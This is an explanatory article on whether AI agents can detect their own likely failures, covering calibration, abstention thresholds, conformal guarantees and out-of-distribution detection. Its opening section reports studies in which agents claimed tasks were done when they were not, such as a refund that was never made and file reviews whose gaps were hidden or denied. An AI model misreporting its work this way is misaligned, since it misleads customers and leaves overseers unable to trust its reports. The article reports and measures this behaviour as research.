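# Can AI agents recognise the limits of their own competence while they are running?

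## What it means for a system to recognise its limits, and how this is measured

An AI agent is a program in which a learned model chooses actions, such as editing files, querying a booking system or moving a robot arm, to carry out a given task. Researchers studying whether an agent can recognise the limits of its competence ask whether any part of the system detects, while it is still running, that the attempt will probably fail or has already failed. Much of the vocabulary comes from work on simpler learned systems, such as image classifiers, where the same question arises.

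Agents often give no sign of recognising that they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated the reservation and refunded 686 dollars to their card. The database had no record of either. Advani calls this *false success*, where the agent claims to have completed the task but the state of the environment contradicts the claim. A crash or a refusal would have alerted someone, but here the customer leaves satisfied and never receives the refund. In simulated customer service with models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, false success made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks. Newer models do something similar. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6,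 to review files. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not touch every file, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs it hid or denied the gap in its final response.

A system is past its *limit of competence* when its probability of success on a task is below the minimum that its use requires. This probability, $P(\text{success} \mid x, s)$, depends on the task $x$ and the system's present state $s$, which includes its tools, its sensors and what it has done so far. The limit therefore depends on the use as well as on the model. A coding agent that solves 35% of its tasks may be good enough for drafts that an engineer will read, but not for changes that go straight into a payment service. The limit can also change during a run because a lens gets dirty, a tool goes offline or an early mistake affects later work.

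A system can compute a *confidence signal* as it runs. This is a number that should rise with the system's chance of success, which nobody observes directly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest way to use this signal with a classifier, which is to release the answer if the signal is at or above a threshold and filter it out otherwise.

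### Where the assessment comes from, and when

People use the word "self-assessment" for at least three arrangements, and evidence about one of them transfers poorly to the others.

The easiest measure to collect is the model's own report. Someone asks the model for its probability of success, or accepts the agent's closing message as true. The same model does the work and writes the report, so a misunderstanding that spoils the work can also spoil the report. A report can also be false when the right information was available. In the file reviews of Smyth and colleagues, the agent's context already contained a record of its tool calls showing which files it had opened. A false report therefore shows that the information did not reach the text, but is only weak evidence that the model lacked it.

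A *learned monitor* instead uses the model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced or the activity of its intermediate layers. An engineer collects past attempts, labels each one a success or a failure, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from this internal data. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, call signals from the internals white-box. They call signals that need only the model's output black-box, such as how well several sampled answers agree. Someone who can reach the model only through a text interface can't use a white-box monitor, and the monitor is itself a learned system with its own limits.

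An *outside check* bypasses the model and examines the input (does this photograph resemble the training photographs?) or the result (do the tests pass, does the database contain the refund?). One query would have exposed the airline agent's failure. According to Lin and colleagues, some of an agent's uncertainty comes from noisy tools and changing environments, and examining the model cannot estimate that part, so agents in particular need such checks. Advani's data on telecom tasks are consistent with this view. In those tasks a simulated user could verify the outcome independently, and false success accounted for only 3% of failures. However, that is 15 cases in a single domain, and other differences between the domains might explain the low rate.

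It matters a great deal which of these makes the system stop when judging the claim that "the model knows its limits", because a good outside check is no evidence about the model. Someone building a system may not care, as long as it stops in time.

It also matters when the estimate is made. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) define what they measure as the probability that an agent succeeds, given the information available at the time of asking. They ask a second agent, built on the same model as the one that writes the code, to estimate this probability.

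- Before the task, the assessing agent has the task description and can read the code, but cannot run or change it.
- During the task, it also has the trajectory so far, meaning the sequence of observations and actions. The researchers ask at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the task, it has the proposed patch and the modified code.

An estimate made before the task starts can prevent a doomed attempt, and one made during the task can stop the attempt before it does damage. An estimate made afterwards can only help decide whether to rely on the result. Lin and colleagues argue that a confidence score at the final step comes too late for agents that make early and irreversible mistakes.

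Two estimates for the same task can differ and both be reasonable when they rest on different information, but more information does not guarantee a better estimate. On a task about a web browser's dark-mode settings, Kaddour and colleagues obtained an estimated chance of success of 45% before any coding and 82% once there was a plausible patch, but the patch failed. This failure does not prove that 82% was wrong, because something with an 82% chance of success still fails 18% of the time, so a confidence signal has to be judged over many tasks.

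### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a system as perfectly calibrated if, for every value $c$, a fraction $c$ of the answers it gives with confidence $c$ are correct. For example, about 80 of 100 answers given with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration is separate from accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one but much worse calibrated, because its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

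The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Sort $n$ cases into $M$ bins by stated confidence. In each bin $B_m$, take the gap between the average confidence and the actual success rate. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Binning can hide calibration errors, because overconfident and underconfident cases in the same bin cancel out. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that binning can only lower the apparent calibration error. Very fine bins, however, hold so few cases each that noise swamps the measurement. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and the number of cases. ECE also discards the sign of the error, so researchers often also report *overconfidence*, which is the mean predicted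 success minus the actual success rate, when this is positive.

*Discrimination* is the ability of a signal to rank successes above failures. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.0. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing them all by ten does not change the AUROC, and the signal does not have to be a probability.

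A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. One of Advani's detectors, with an AUROC of about 0.83, caught 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of the transcripts for human review, but half of those flags were false alarms. Jaeger and colleagues point out that AUROC can also rise when the classifier gets worse. Some methods for producing a confidence signal alter the classifier itself, which changes which cases count as failures. A method that makes the classifier worse may add failures that are easy to spot, and these raise its AUROC. Small samples also make AUROC estimates imprecise. On 100 coding tasks, Kaddour and colleagues measured a pre-task AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75.

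### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster can get a perfect ECE by stating the overall success rate every time, and can shift every stated probability by the same amount without changing the AUROC. The Brier score penalises both, because its expected value is lowest only when the stated probability equals the true one. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *strictly proper*. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, trace the idea to the problem of motivating forecasters, with meteorologists among the first, to report what they really believe.

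The proof takes one line of algebra. Let $p$ be the true probability of success and $c$ the stated one. With probability $p$ the task succeeds and the penalty is $(1-c)^2$. With probability $1-p$ it fails and the penalty is $c^2$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p - 2pc + c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

where the last step adds and subtracts $p^2$. The term $p(1-p)$ comes from the task, and nothing the forecaster states can change it. The term $(c-p)^2$ is the price of misstatement, and it vanishes only at $c = p$.

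Suppose the true probability is 0.7. With a squared penalty, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30. The squaring is necessary because if the penalty were the absolute difference between statement and outcome, stating 70% would give 0.42 and stating 100% only 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a model's confidence in its own prediction. A model trained on this score does best by setting its confidence to the probability that the prediction is right. This gives the model an incentive to report this probability, but does not ensure that it can estimate it well.

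### Two forecasters

Suppose half the tasks in a batch succeed. Forecaster A gives every task a 50% chance of success. Forecaster B gives 95% to each task that will succeed and 90% to each task that will fail.

| | A | B | B after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated on successes | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Stated on failures | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 42.5 points | 0 |
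| ECE with ten bins | 0 | 47.5 points | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.406 | 0 |

(B's ECE also shows the trouble with bins. With ten bins of the kind Guo and colleagues use, 90% and 95% fall in different bins, with gaps of 90 and 5 points, which average 47.5. With five bins they share one, the slight underconfidence on successes offsets part of the error on failures, and the result is 42.5.)

A is useful for decisions about the whole batch. A manager can expect about 100 successes from 200 tasks, set money aside for rework, or conclude that a 50% success rate does not justify running the agent. A doesn't help anyone choose which tasks to check, but B does: a reviewer with time for half the tasks can take the lower-scored half and catch every failure. However, treating B's scores as probabilities is dangerous. A rule that lets the agent proceed above 80% would pass every task, and half of them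 would fail. A has the better Brier score even though it doesn't help with choosing tasks to check, so ranking has to be measured separately.

B's fault is much easier to fix than A's. An engineer can use held-out cases with known outcomes to fit a function that maps B's numbers to the observed success rates. Guo and colleagues describe several such methods, including *Platt scaling*, which passes the score through an S-shaped curve with two fitted parameters. No such function can fix A's fault, because A assigns the same number to tasks with different outcomes. Real agents can combine both faults. When Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex assess finished patches, its estimates had an ECE of 0.42, which Platt scaling cut to 0.01. The AUROC was 0.58, and a rescaling that preserves order cannot raise it, so the corrected estimates would be right on average but nearly useless for telling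 good patches from bad ones.

### Noise, ignorance and distribution shift

A system that states 50% confidence may be uncertain because of noise in the world (*aleatoric* uncertainty) or because it lacks knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles the second. The difference may not matter if the system has to answer at once, but it matters when the system can refuse, wait or gather information, because looking something up can reduce ignorance but not noise. The boundary between the two depends on how one models the situation. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that full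 knowledge of the coin's physical state would make the toss more predictable, so some of the noise would turn out to be ignorance. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that the two-way split is too simple to help with agents that interact over many turns. For an agent, the practical question is probably whether any action available to it would reduce the uncertainty.

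*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it now receives. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts pictures into apes and bears. A breed of ape missing from the training pictures is a shift, but it still has a correct label, while a meerkat or a house number has none. Shift is different from failure, since the classifier may well label the new ape correctly and may get an ordinary bear wrong. Jaeger and colleagues therefore want researchers to test a confidence signal against the classifier's actual errors rather than against a label for unusual inputs. Shift can also make the signal itself unreliable. The recalibration methods of Guo and colleagues assume that later cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and a trained monitor similarly depends on its training data. In Advani's study, a simple text-based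 detector of false success had an AUROC of 0.85 on new tasks from familiar domains. This fell to 0.70 when Advani trained the detector on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, and rose to 0.83 with a hundred labelled examples of each class from the new domain.

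## Setting the rule for when to abstain

To act on a confidence signal, a system needs a rule for when to stop answering. *Selective prediction* means letting a system answer some cases and abstain on the rest. The usual rule is a confidence threshold, with cases below it going to a person or a slower model. An engineer can calculate the threshold from the harm an error does and the work a review takes, or choose it on held-out cases so that the error rate stays under a target. A similar rule can stop a model partway through a chain of reasoning.

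### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs $C_e$, abstaining costs $C_r$ and a right answer costs nothing. If the answer is right with probability $p$, answering costs $(1-p)C_e$ on average. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_e > C_r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If an error carries a loss of 100 and a human review a loss of 10, the system should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below $1 - 10/100$, or 90%. At 95%, answering has an expected loss of 5, half that of a review. At 80%, the expected loss is 20. Reviewers also make mistakes, which add to the expected loss from abstaining. If a reviewer gets 2% of cases wrong, the expected loss of each review rises by 2, to 12, and the threshold falls to 88%.

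The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who derived it in 1957. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow covered both a fixed penalty for abstaining and a cap on how often the system may abstain. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the abstention rate varies with the threshold. This calculation needs no labels, but it requires exact probabilities, which trained networks rarely produce.

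When some errors cost more than others, the classifier should compare $C_r$ with the expected cost of its answer, averaged over the possible true labels. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) call this expected cost the conditional risk in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. Suppose that calling a malignant mole benign costs 1,000 and a doctor's review costs 10. If a classifier is 98% sure that a mole is benign, the conditional risk of that answer is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the case should go to a doctor.

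Often nobody can put a number on the harm done by a wrong answer or an abstention. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Designers can instead set a maximum error rate on answered cases and have the system answer as many as possible, or set the share of cases it must answer and have it make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the system answers when the conditional risk is below a cutoff, and only the value of the cutoff changes.

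If the target is an error rate or a share of cases to answer, developers can set the cutoff using held-out cases, so the signal only has to rank cases well. If they apply Chow's 90% cutoff directly to the signal, it must also be calibrated.

### The risk-coverage curve

*Coverage* is the share of cases that the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate on those cases. A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold falls. Here are ten invented cases, sorted from most to least confident. Each row gives the result of answering that case and all those above it.

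| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.84 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.75 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

The curve stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25% at the confident error, falls to 14% at 70% coverage and then rises unevenly to 30%. Its value at 100% coverage depends only on the classifier's accuracy, but the rest of the curve also depends on the ranking. A perfect ranking would put the three errors last, so the curve would stay at zero up to 70% coverage.

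With the costs used above, Chow's threshold of 0.90 does badly on these ten cases. The system answers five and gets one wrong, so the total cost is 100 for the error plus 50 for reviewing the other five, or 150. Sending all ten to a reviewer would cost only 100. A threshold of 0.95 gives the lowest total cost, 70. The five cases answered at 0.90 have an average confidence of about 95%, but only 80% of the answers are right. The scores are therefore overconfident here, though ten cases are far too few to establish this for a real system.

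*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) measured a real curve for Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an old model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The system decided whether to answer using the model's own stated confidence. When it answered nearly all the questions, 23.6% of its answers were wrong. A threshold of 0.71 cut the error rate to 9.4%, with 63.7% of questions answered, and a threshold of 0.92 cut it to 1.9% (one error in 52 answers), with 17.3% answered. Few settings are available between these two, because the model stated a confidence of about 0.9 on 137 of the questions and a threshold has to accept all of them or none.

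### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

The obvious way to meet a 5% error target, taking the lowest threshold with a held-out error rate of at most 5%, often fails. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tried it on synthetic data with 200 held-out cases, and the true error rate exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials. The held-out error rate is a noisy estimate, and searching across many thresholds tends to pick one where the noise makes the error rate look too low.

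Geifman and El-Yaniv replace the observed error rate with an upper bound on the true one. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence signal, $m$ labelled held-out cases, a target error rate $r^*$ and a tolerated probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. The algorithm then runs a binary search:

1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence.
2. Use the score of the middle case as a trial threshold. Count the $n$ cases at or above it and the $e$ errors among them.
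3. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate of answered cases by solving the equation below.
4. If $b$ is under the target, try a lower threshold, so as to answer more cases. Otherwise try a higher one. Each new trial splits the remaining range in half.
5. After $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ trials, return the last threshold and its bound.

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

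The left side is the probability of seeing $e$ errors or fewer in $n$ cases if the true error rate were $b$. A higher true rate would make so few errors even less likely. With no errors, the equation simplifies to $(1-b)^n = \delta/k$. For example, with 5,000 held-out cases and $\delta = 0.001$, 500 answered cases without an error give a bound of about 1.9%. Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ corrects for looking at the same data $k$ times. The user still has to check the returned bound, because it can be far from the target when the signal is poor.

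The best-known result is on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The target was a 2% *top-5* error rate, where an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the classifier's five best guesses. The algorithm guaranteed this with probability 99.9%, at a coverage of 54% for the network VGG-16 and 59% for ResNet-50. With only one guess allowed, a 2% target reduced coverage to 23% and 26%, respectively. Both networks and these figures are long out of date, but the method is still in use.

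Later versions account for the binary search more cautiously, because the thresholds it tries depend on the labels and are not fixed in advance. Zhou and Wang divide $\delta$ by the total number of candidate thresholds. With 200 held-out cases and $\delta = 0.1$, certifying a 5% error rate then takes at least 149 answered cases with no errors. The choice of bound matters even more. Hoeffding's inequality, a common textbook bound, would need 1,520 error-free answered cases, so with 200 it could not certify even a perfect classifier.

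*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows the effect of this caution on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier was 92.9% accurate, and the bounds had to hold for 315 combinations of signal, threshold and sample size at once. With 1,000 held-out images and a 5% target error rate, a threshold on the entropy of the classifier's output (how evenly it spreads its probability over the classes) gave 84.8% coverage. The error rate on the answered test images was only 2.05%, so the system abstained on many images that it could have answered while staying within the target. With 250 held-out images, no threshold on a signal that measured distance from typical members of the predicted class could be certified to meet the target. The system then abstains on everything, and Gogulapati reports the error rate as undefined instead of zero.

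A claim of "5% guaranteed error" can therefore refer to the target, the computed bound or the error rate on a test set, but only the bound supports a guarantee.

### Training the reject option into the network

A better bound cannot fix a signal that ranks cases badly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the gap between a real selective classifier and an ideal one into five parts: noise in the task, the limits of the model, poor ranking, too little data, and differences between test and deployment data. Training the network to abstain is mainly meant to improve the ranking.

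SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, introduced, is a network with three outputs on a shared body. One output predicts the label. Another gives a number between 0 and 1 that decides whether to answer. A third also predicts the label, but serves only during training. The user picks a target coverage $c$ beforehand, and training minimises

$$\text{selective risk} + \lambda \,\max(0,\; c - \text{coverage})^2$$

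averaged with the ordinary loss of the third output. The penalty prevents the network from reaching a low error rate by answering almost nothing. The third output is there because the network could otherwise settle on an easy fraction $c$ of the training set before it had learned useful features. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this training to an exam in which students may choose five questions out of ten: a student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who has to study them all.

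Training does not hit the target coverage exactly. A SelectiveNet trained to answer 75% of images answered 80% of new ones, so its designers then reset the threshold using held-out images, which do not need to be labelled. Resetting the threshold does not guarantee an error rate, but the 2017 algorithm can provide that guarantee.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat the classifier as a gambler who divides a stake among the classes and may keep some of it back. The network gets one extra output for the part held back, $q_0$. If $q_y$ is the share placed on the correct class and $o$ is the payoff, the loss is

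$$-\log(o\,q_y + q_0)$$

With a payoff of 2, the best stake on a class with a 90% chance is 80% of the money. At a 60% chance the best stake is 20%, and at 50% it is nothing. The share held back can therefore be used as a signal for abstaining. One trained network works for every coverage, whereas SelectiveNet needs a separate training run for each. However, a low payoff can make the network abstain on everything. On CIFAR-10, payoffs below 6.3 worked only after 100 rounds of ordinary training.

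The two papers report these error rates on CIFAR-10, with a threshold on the ordinary network's highest class probability for comparison:

| Coverage | Ordinary network | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% |

The gains are modest. Deep Gamblers starts from a more accurate classifier, so its lead at high coverage is partly due to that accuracy rather than to better abstention. At 70% coverage, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is fewer than ten images. For most purposes, a threshold on an ordinary network seems a sensible place to start, especially since it requires no retraining.

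### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* also sets a threshold from held-out cases, but it can do so without estimating an error rate at each candidate threshold. In its standard form the system outputs a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the steps for a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$:

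1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits input $x$ badly, such as one minus the probability that the classifier gives to $y$.
2. Compute this score for the correct label of each of $n$ held-out cases.
3. Sort the scores and let $\hat q$ be the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most $\hat q$.

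With 500 held-out cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\hat q$ is the 451st smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the correct label if that score is among the first 451, which has a probability of 451/501, or just over 90%. This holds for any classifier and any data distribution, provided the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee holds even if the score is useless, but the sets are then large and arbitrary.

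A natural rule is to answer only when the set contains exactly one label, but more than 10% of those answers may be wrong, because the 90% coverage applies to all cases together. In 1,000 cases, about 100 sets may miss the correct label. If 400 sets contain a single label and all 100 misses are among them, a quarter of the system's answers are wrong.

Bounding the error rate on answered cases directly is harder. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes *conformal risk control*, which keeps the expected value of a chosen loss below a limit. The method requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold moves, but selective risk goes up and down, as in the table of ten cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) removes this requirement by basing the bound on how stable the chosen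 threshold is, using an estimate from resampling the held-out cases.

A conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible held-out samples and new cases, so an unlucky held-out sample can give a threshold that misses its target. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm limits the chance of such a sample to $\delta$.

### Why there is no guarantee for each input

Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer would like a guarantee for that input, but a guarantee may hold only on average across inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for the expected fall in blood pressure. Ranges that are right for 95% of all patients can be wrong for every patient under 25, if the under-25s are at most 5% of the patients and the ranges are right for enough of the older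 ones.

No method can close this gap without further assumptions. When an input varies continuously, the held-out data almost never contain the same input twice, and the outcome could behave differently at the input in question. Barber and colleagues build on earlier proofs that, without such assumptions, a method with a valid guarantee at every input must produce ranges of infinite average length at almost every input.

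Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, 95% accuracy within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude solution is to make the ranges wide enough to be right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of its members. The paper proves that essentially no method can do better when the guarantee has to cover every possible group of at least that size.

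An engineer can still get a guarantee for groups named in advance by calibrating a separate threshold for each kind of task, provided each kind has enough held-out cases. If a system uses one pooled threshold, "95% reliable" describes the whole mixture of cases and may be badly wrong for the kind of case at hand. A single threshold can also affect groups of people unequally.

### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

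All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested selective classifiers on increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images. As the corruption grew, accuracy at a given coverage fell farther below what an ideal ranking would achieve, and abstaining no longer separated the easy images from the hard ones.

Zhou and Wang tested how the guarantee is affected when calibration and test data differ in difficulty. They generated six groups of cases of varying difficulty and set thresholds with valid bounds, allowing a 10% chance that the error rate would exceed its target. When both the calibration and test data mixed all six groups, the error rate exceeded its target in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, it did so in 9% to 30% of trials. For a detector of AI-generated images with a 20%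 error target, the guarantee never failed when the test data included images from at most one of the three hardest image generators, and always failed when it included images from all three.

The rule can still limit errors when the quality of the input drops, though. Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 6 frames of each video instead of up to 18 and kept the threshold at 0.71. The error rate on answered questions stayed at about 9%, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. Ortiz still considers the model overconfident, because its median stated confidence stayed at 0.9 with a third of the frames. This seems too harsh, since average confidence fell by about 3 percentage points and accuracy by about 4, and calibration requires confidence to follow accuracy, not the number of frames. A test using the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer letters is more worrying. When the model saw only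 the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but its average top probability barely moved, from 0.871 to 0.861.

One remedy is to *reweight* the held-out cases. Suppose night photographs make up 10% of the held-out cases but half of those in deployment. If the system answers the same share of day and night cases, and its error rate on answered cases is 2% by day and 12% at night, its overall error rate is 3% on the held-out cases and 7% in deployment. Weighting each night case by 50/10 and each day case by 50/90 corrects the held-out average to 7%. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), such weights restore the guarantee under *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers does not. The engineer has to know or estimate the weights, and large weights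 make the estimate less precise. In this example, 1,000 weighted cases give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones. Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of input that are missing from the held-out data.

As a cautious alternative, Zhou and Wang calibrated on each known group separately and used the strictest threshold. This mostly restored the error rate, but with a 10% target it cut coverage from 62% to 2%.

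Another remedy is to keep updating the estimate. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) labels a random sample of recent cases and recomputes an upper bound on selective risk over a moving window. If the bound rises above the target, the operator can raise the threshold. This method makes no assumption about how conditions have changed, but it needs a steady supply of new labels. Some of these must come from cases the system answered, because reviewing only the abstentions doesn't reveal errors in its answers.

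Without fresh labels or knowledge of the shift, there is very little basis for a guarantee. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier hardness results that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about the problem or a system that may decline to act on some inputs. Some of the work it reviews also lets the system reject an entire batch of new data. To do this well, the system has to detect from the inputs alone that they have changed.

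## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A classifier can be confident about an input unlike anything it was trained on, so low confidence is an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity. One trained on cats and dogs should be unsure about an aeroplane, but it may give nearly all the probability to one of its two labels. Researchers have therefore designed detectors for *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the training data. They disagree about whether unfamiliarity is the right thing to detect, since it is not the same as failure.

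### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network becomes almost certain of its answer if the input moves far enough from the training data in almost any direction. The networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of pieces. Within each piece, the score of every class is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The classifier turns these scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$, called *logits*, into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

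$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Now multiply an input $x$ by a larger and larger number $\alpha$. The pieces are convex and there are finitely many of them, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls steadily ahead of the others. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probability of that class tends to 1. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives 88% confidence and a lead of 20 gives more than 99.9999%. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to recalibrate a network, only delays this. Networks built from units that respond only near particular training points behave as one would hope, and give every class about the same probability far from the data.

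Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues still found high confidence on unfamiliar images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 95% confidence on its own test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on blurred noise. Multiplying random noise by about 8 was typically enough to reach 99.9% confidence. When the researchers brought these inputs back into the valid pixel range, the network was still over 95% confident on nearly all of them.

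The researchers then trained the network to give every class the same probability on noise, including the most misleading noise an optimiser could find. Average confidence fell to 26% on house numbers but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other objects. Accuracy on the ordinary test images did not fall. The training therefore did not reduce confidence on new objects that look broadly like those in the training data.

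### New objects, new conditions and ordinary hard cases

In the earlier example of a classifier that sorts apes from bears, the meerkat is a *semantic* or *new-class shift*. An ape of an unfamiliar breed and a familiar ape photographed with an infrared camera are both covariate shifts. A bear mostly hidden behind a tree is an ordinary hard case that could easily have been in the training set.

The classifier should always abstain on the meerkat. It should abstain on the infrared ape only if it is likely to misclassify it, because rejecting every infrared photograph might mean rejecting everything taken at night. It may also need to abstain on the hidden bear, which a perfect OOD detector would let through.

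Some new classes are also harder to notice than others. Researchers call a meerkat *near-OOD* here because it resembles the known classes, and a house number *far-OOD* because it does not.

### Scores from the classifier's output

The most common detector uses the *maximum softmax probability*, which is the probability of the predicted class:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x)$$

A low probability counts as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. However, Jaeger and colleagues found that accurate networks often produce probabilities so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer (a large image network) on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. Someone who compares a new detector with the 32-bit version may credit it with an improvement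 that comes only from avoiding this rounding.

The *energy score* uses the logits before the softmax:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

A high energy counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. Adding the same positive amount to every logit lowers the energy but leaves the softmax unchanged. For example, logits of 10 and 8 give the same maximum probability as logits of 2 and 0 (88%), but the energies are −10.1 and −2.1, so the second input looks less familiar. Using the energy helps if the network tends to produce large logits for the kinds of objects it knows. It doesn't help with the inputs in the theorem, because the leading logit usually keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, which lowers the energy and makes the input look more familiar.

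### Distances between features

The last layer of a classifier works on a list of numbers, called *features*, that the earlier layers have computed from the input. A detector can measure how far these features $e(x)$ are from those of the training data. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures this relative to the usual spread of the features:

$$d_c^2(x) = (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} \,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

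Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary together within a class. The detector flags the input if its distance to the nearest class is above a threshold.

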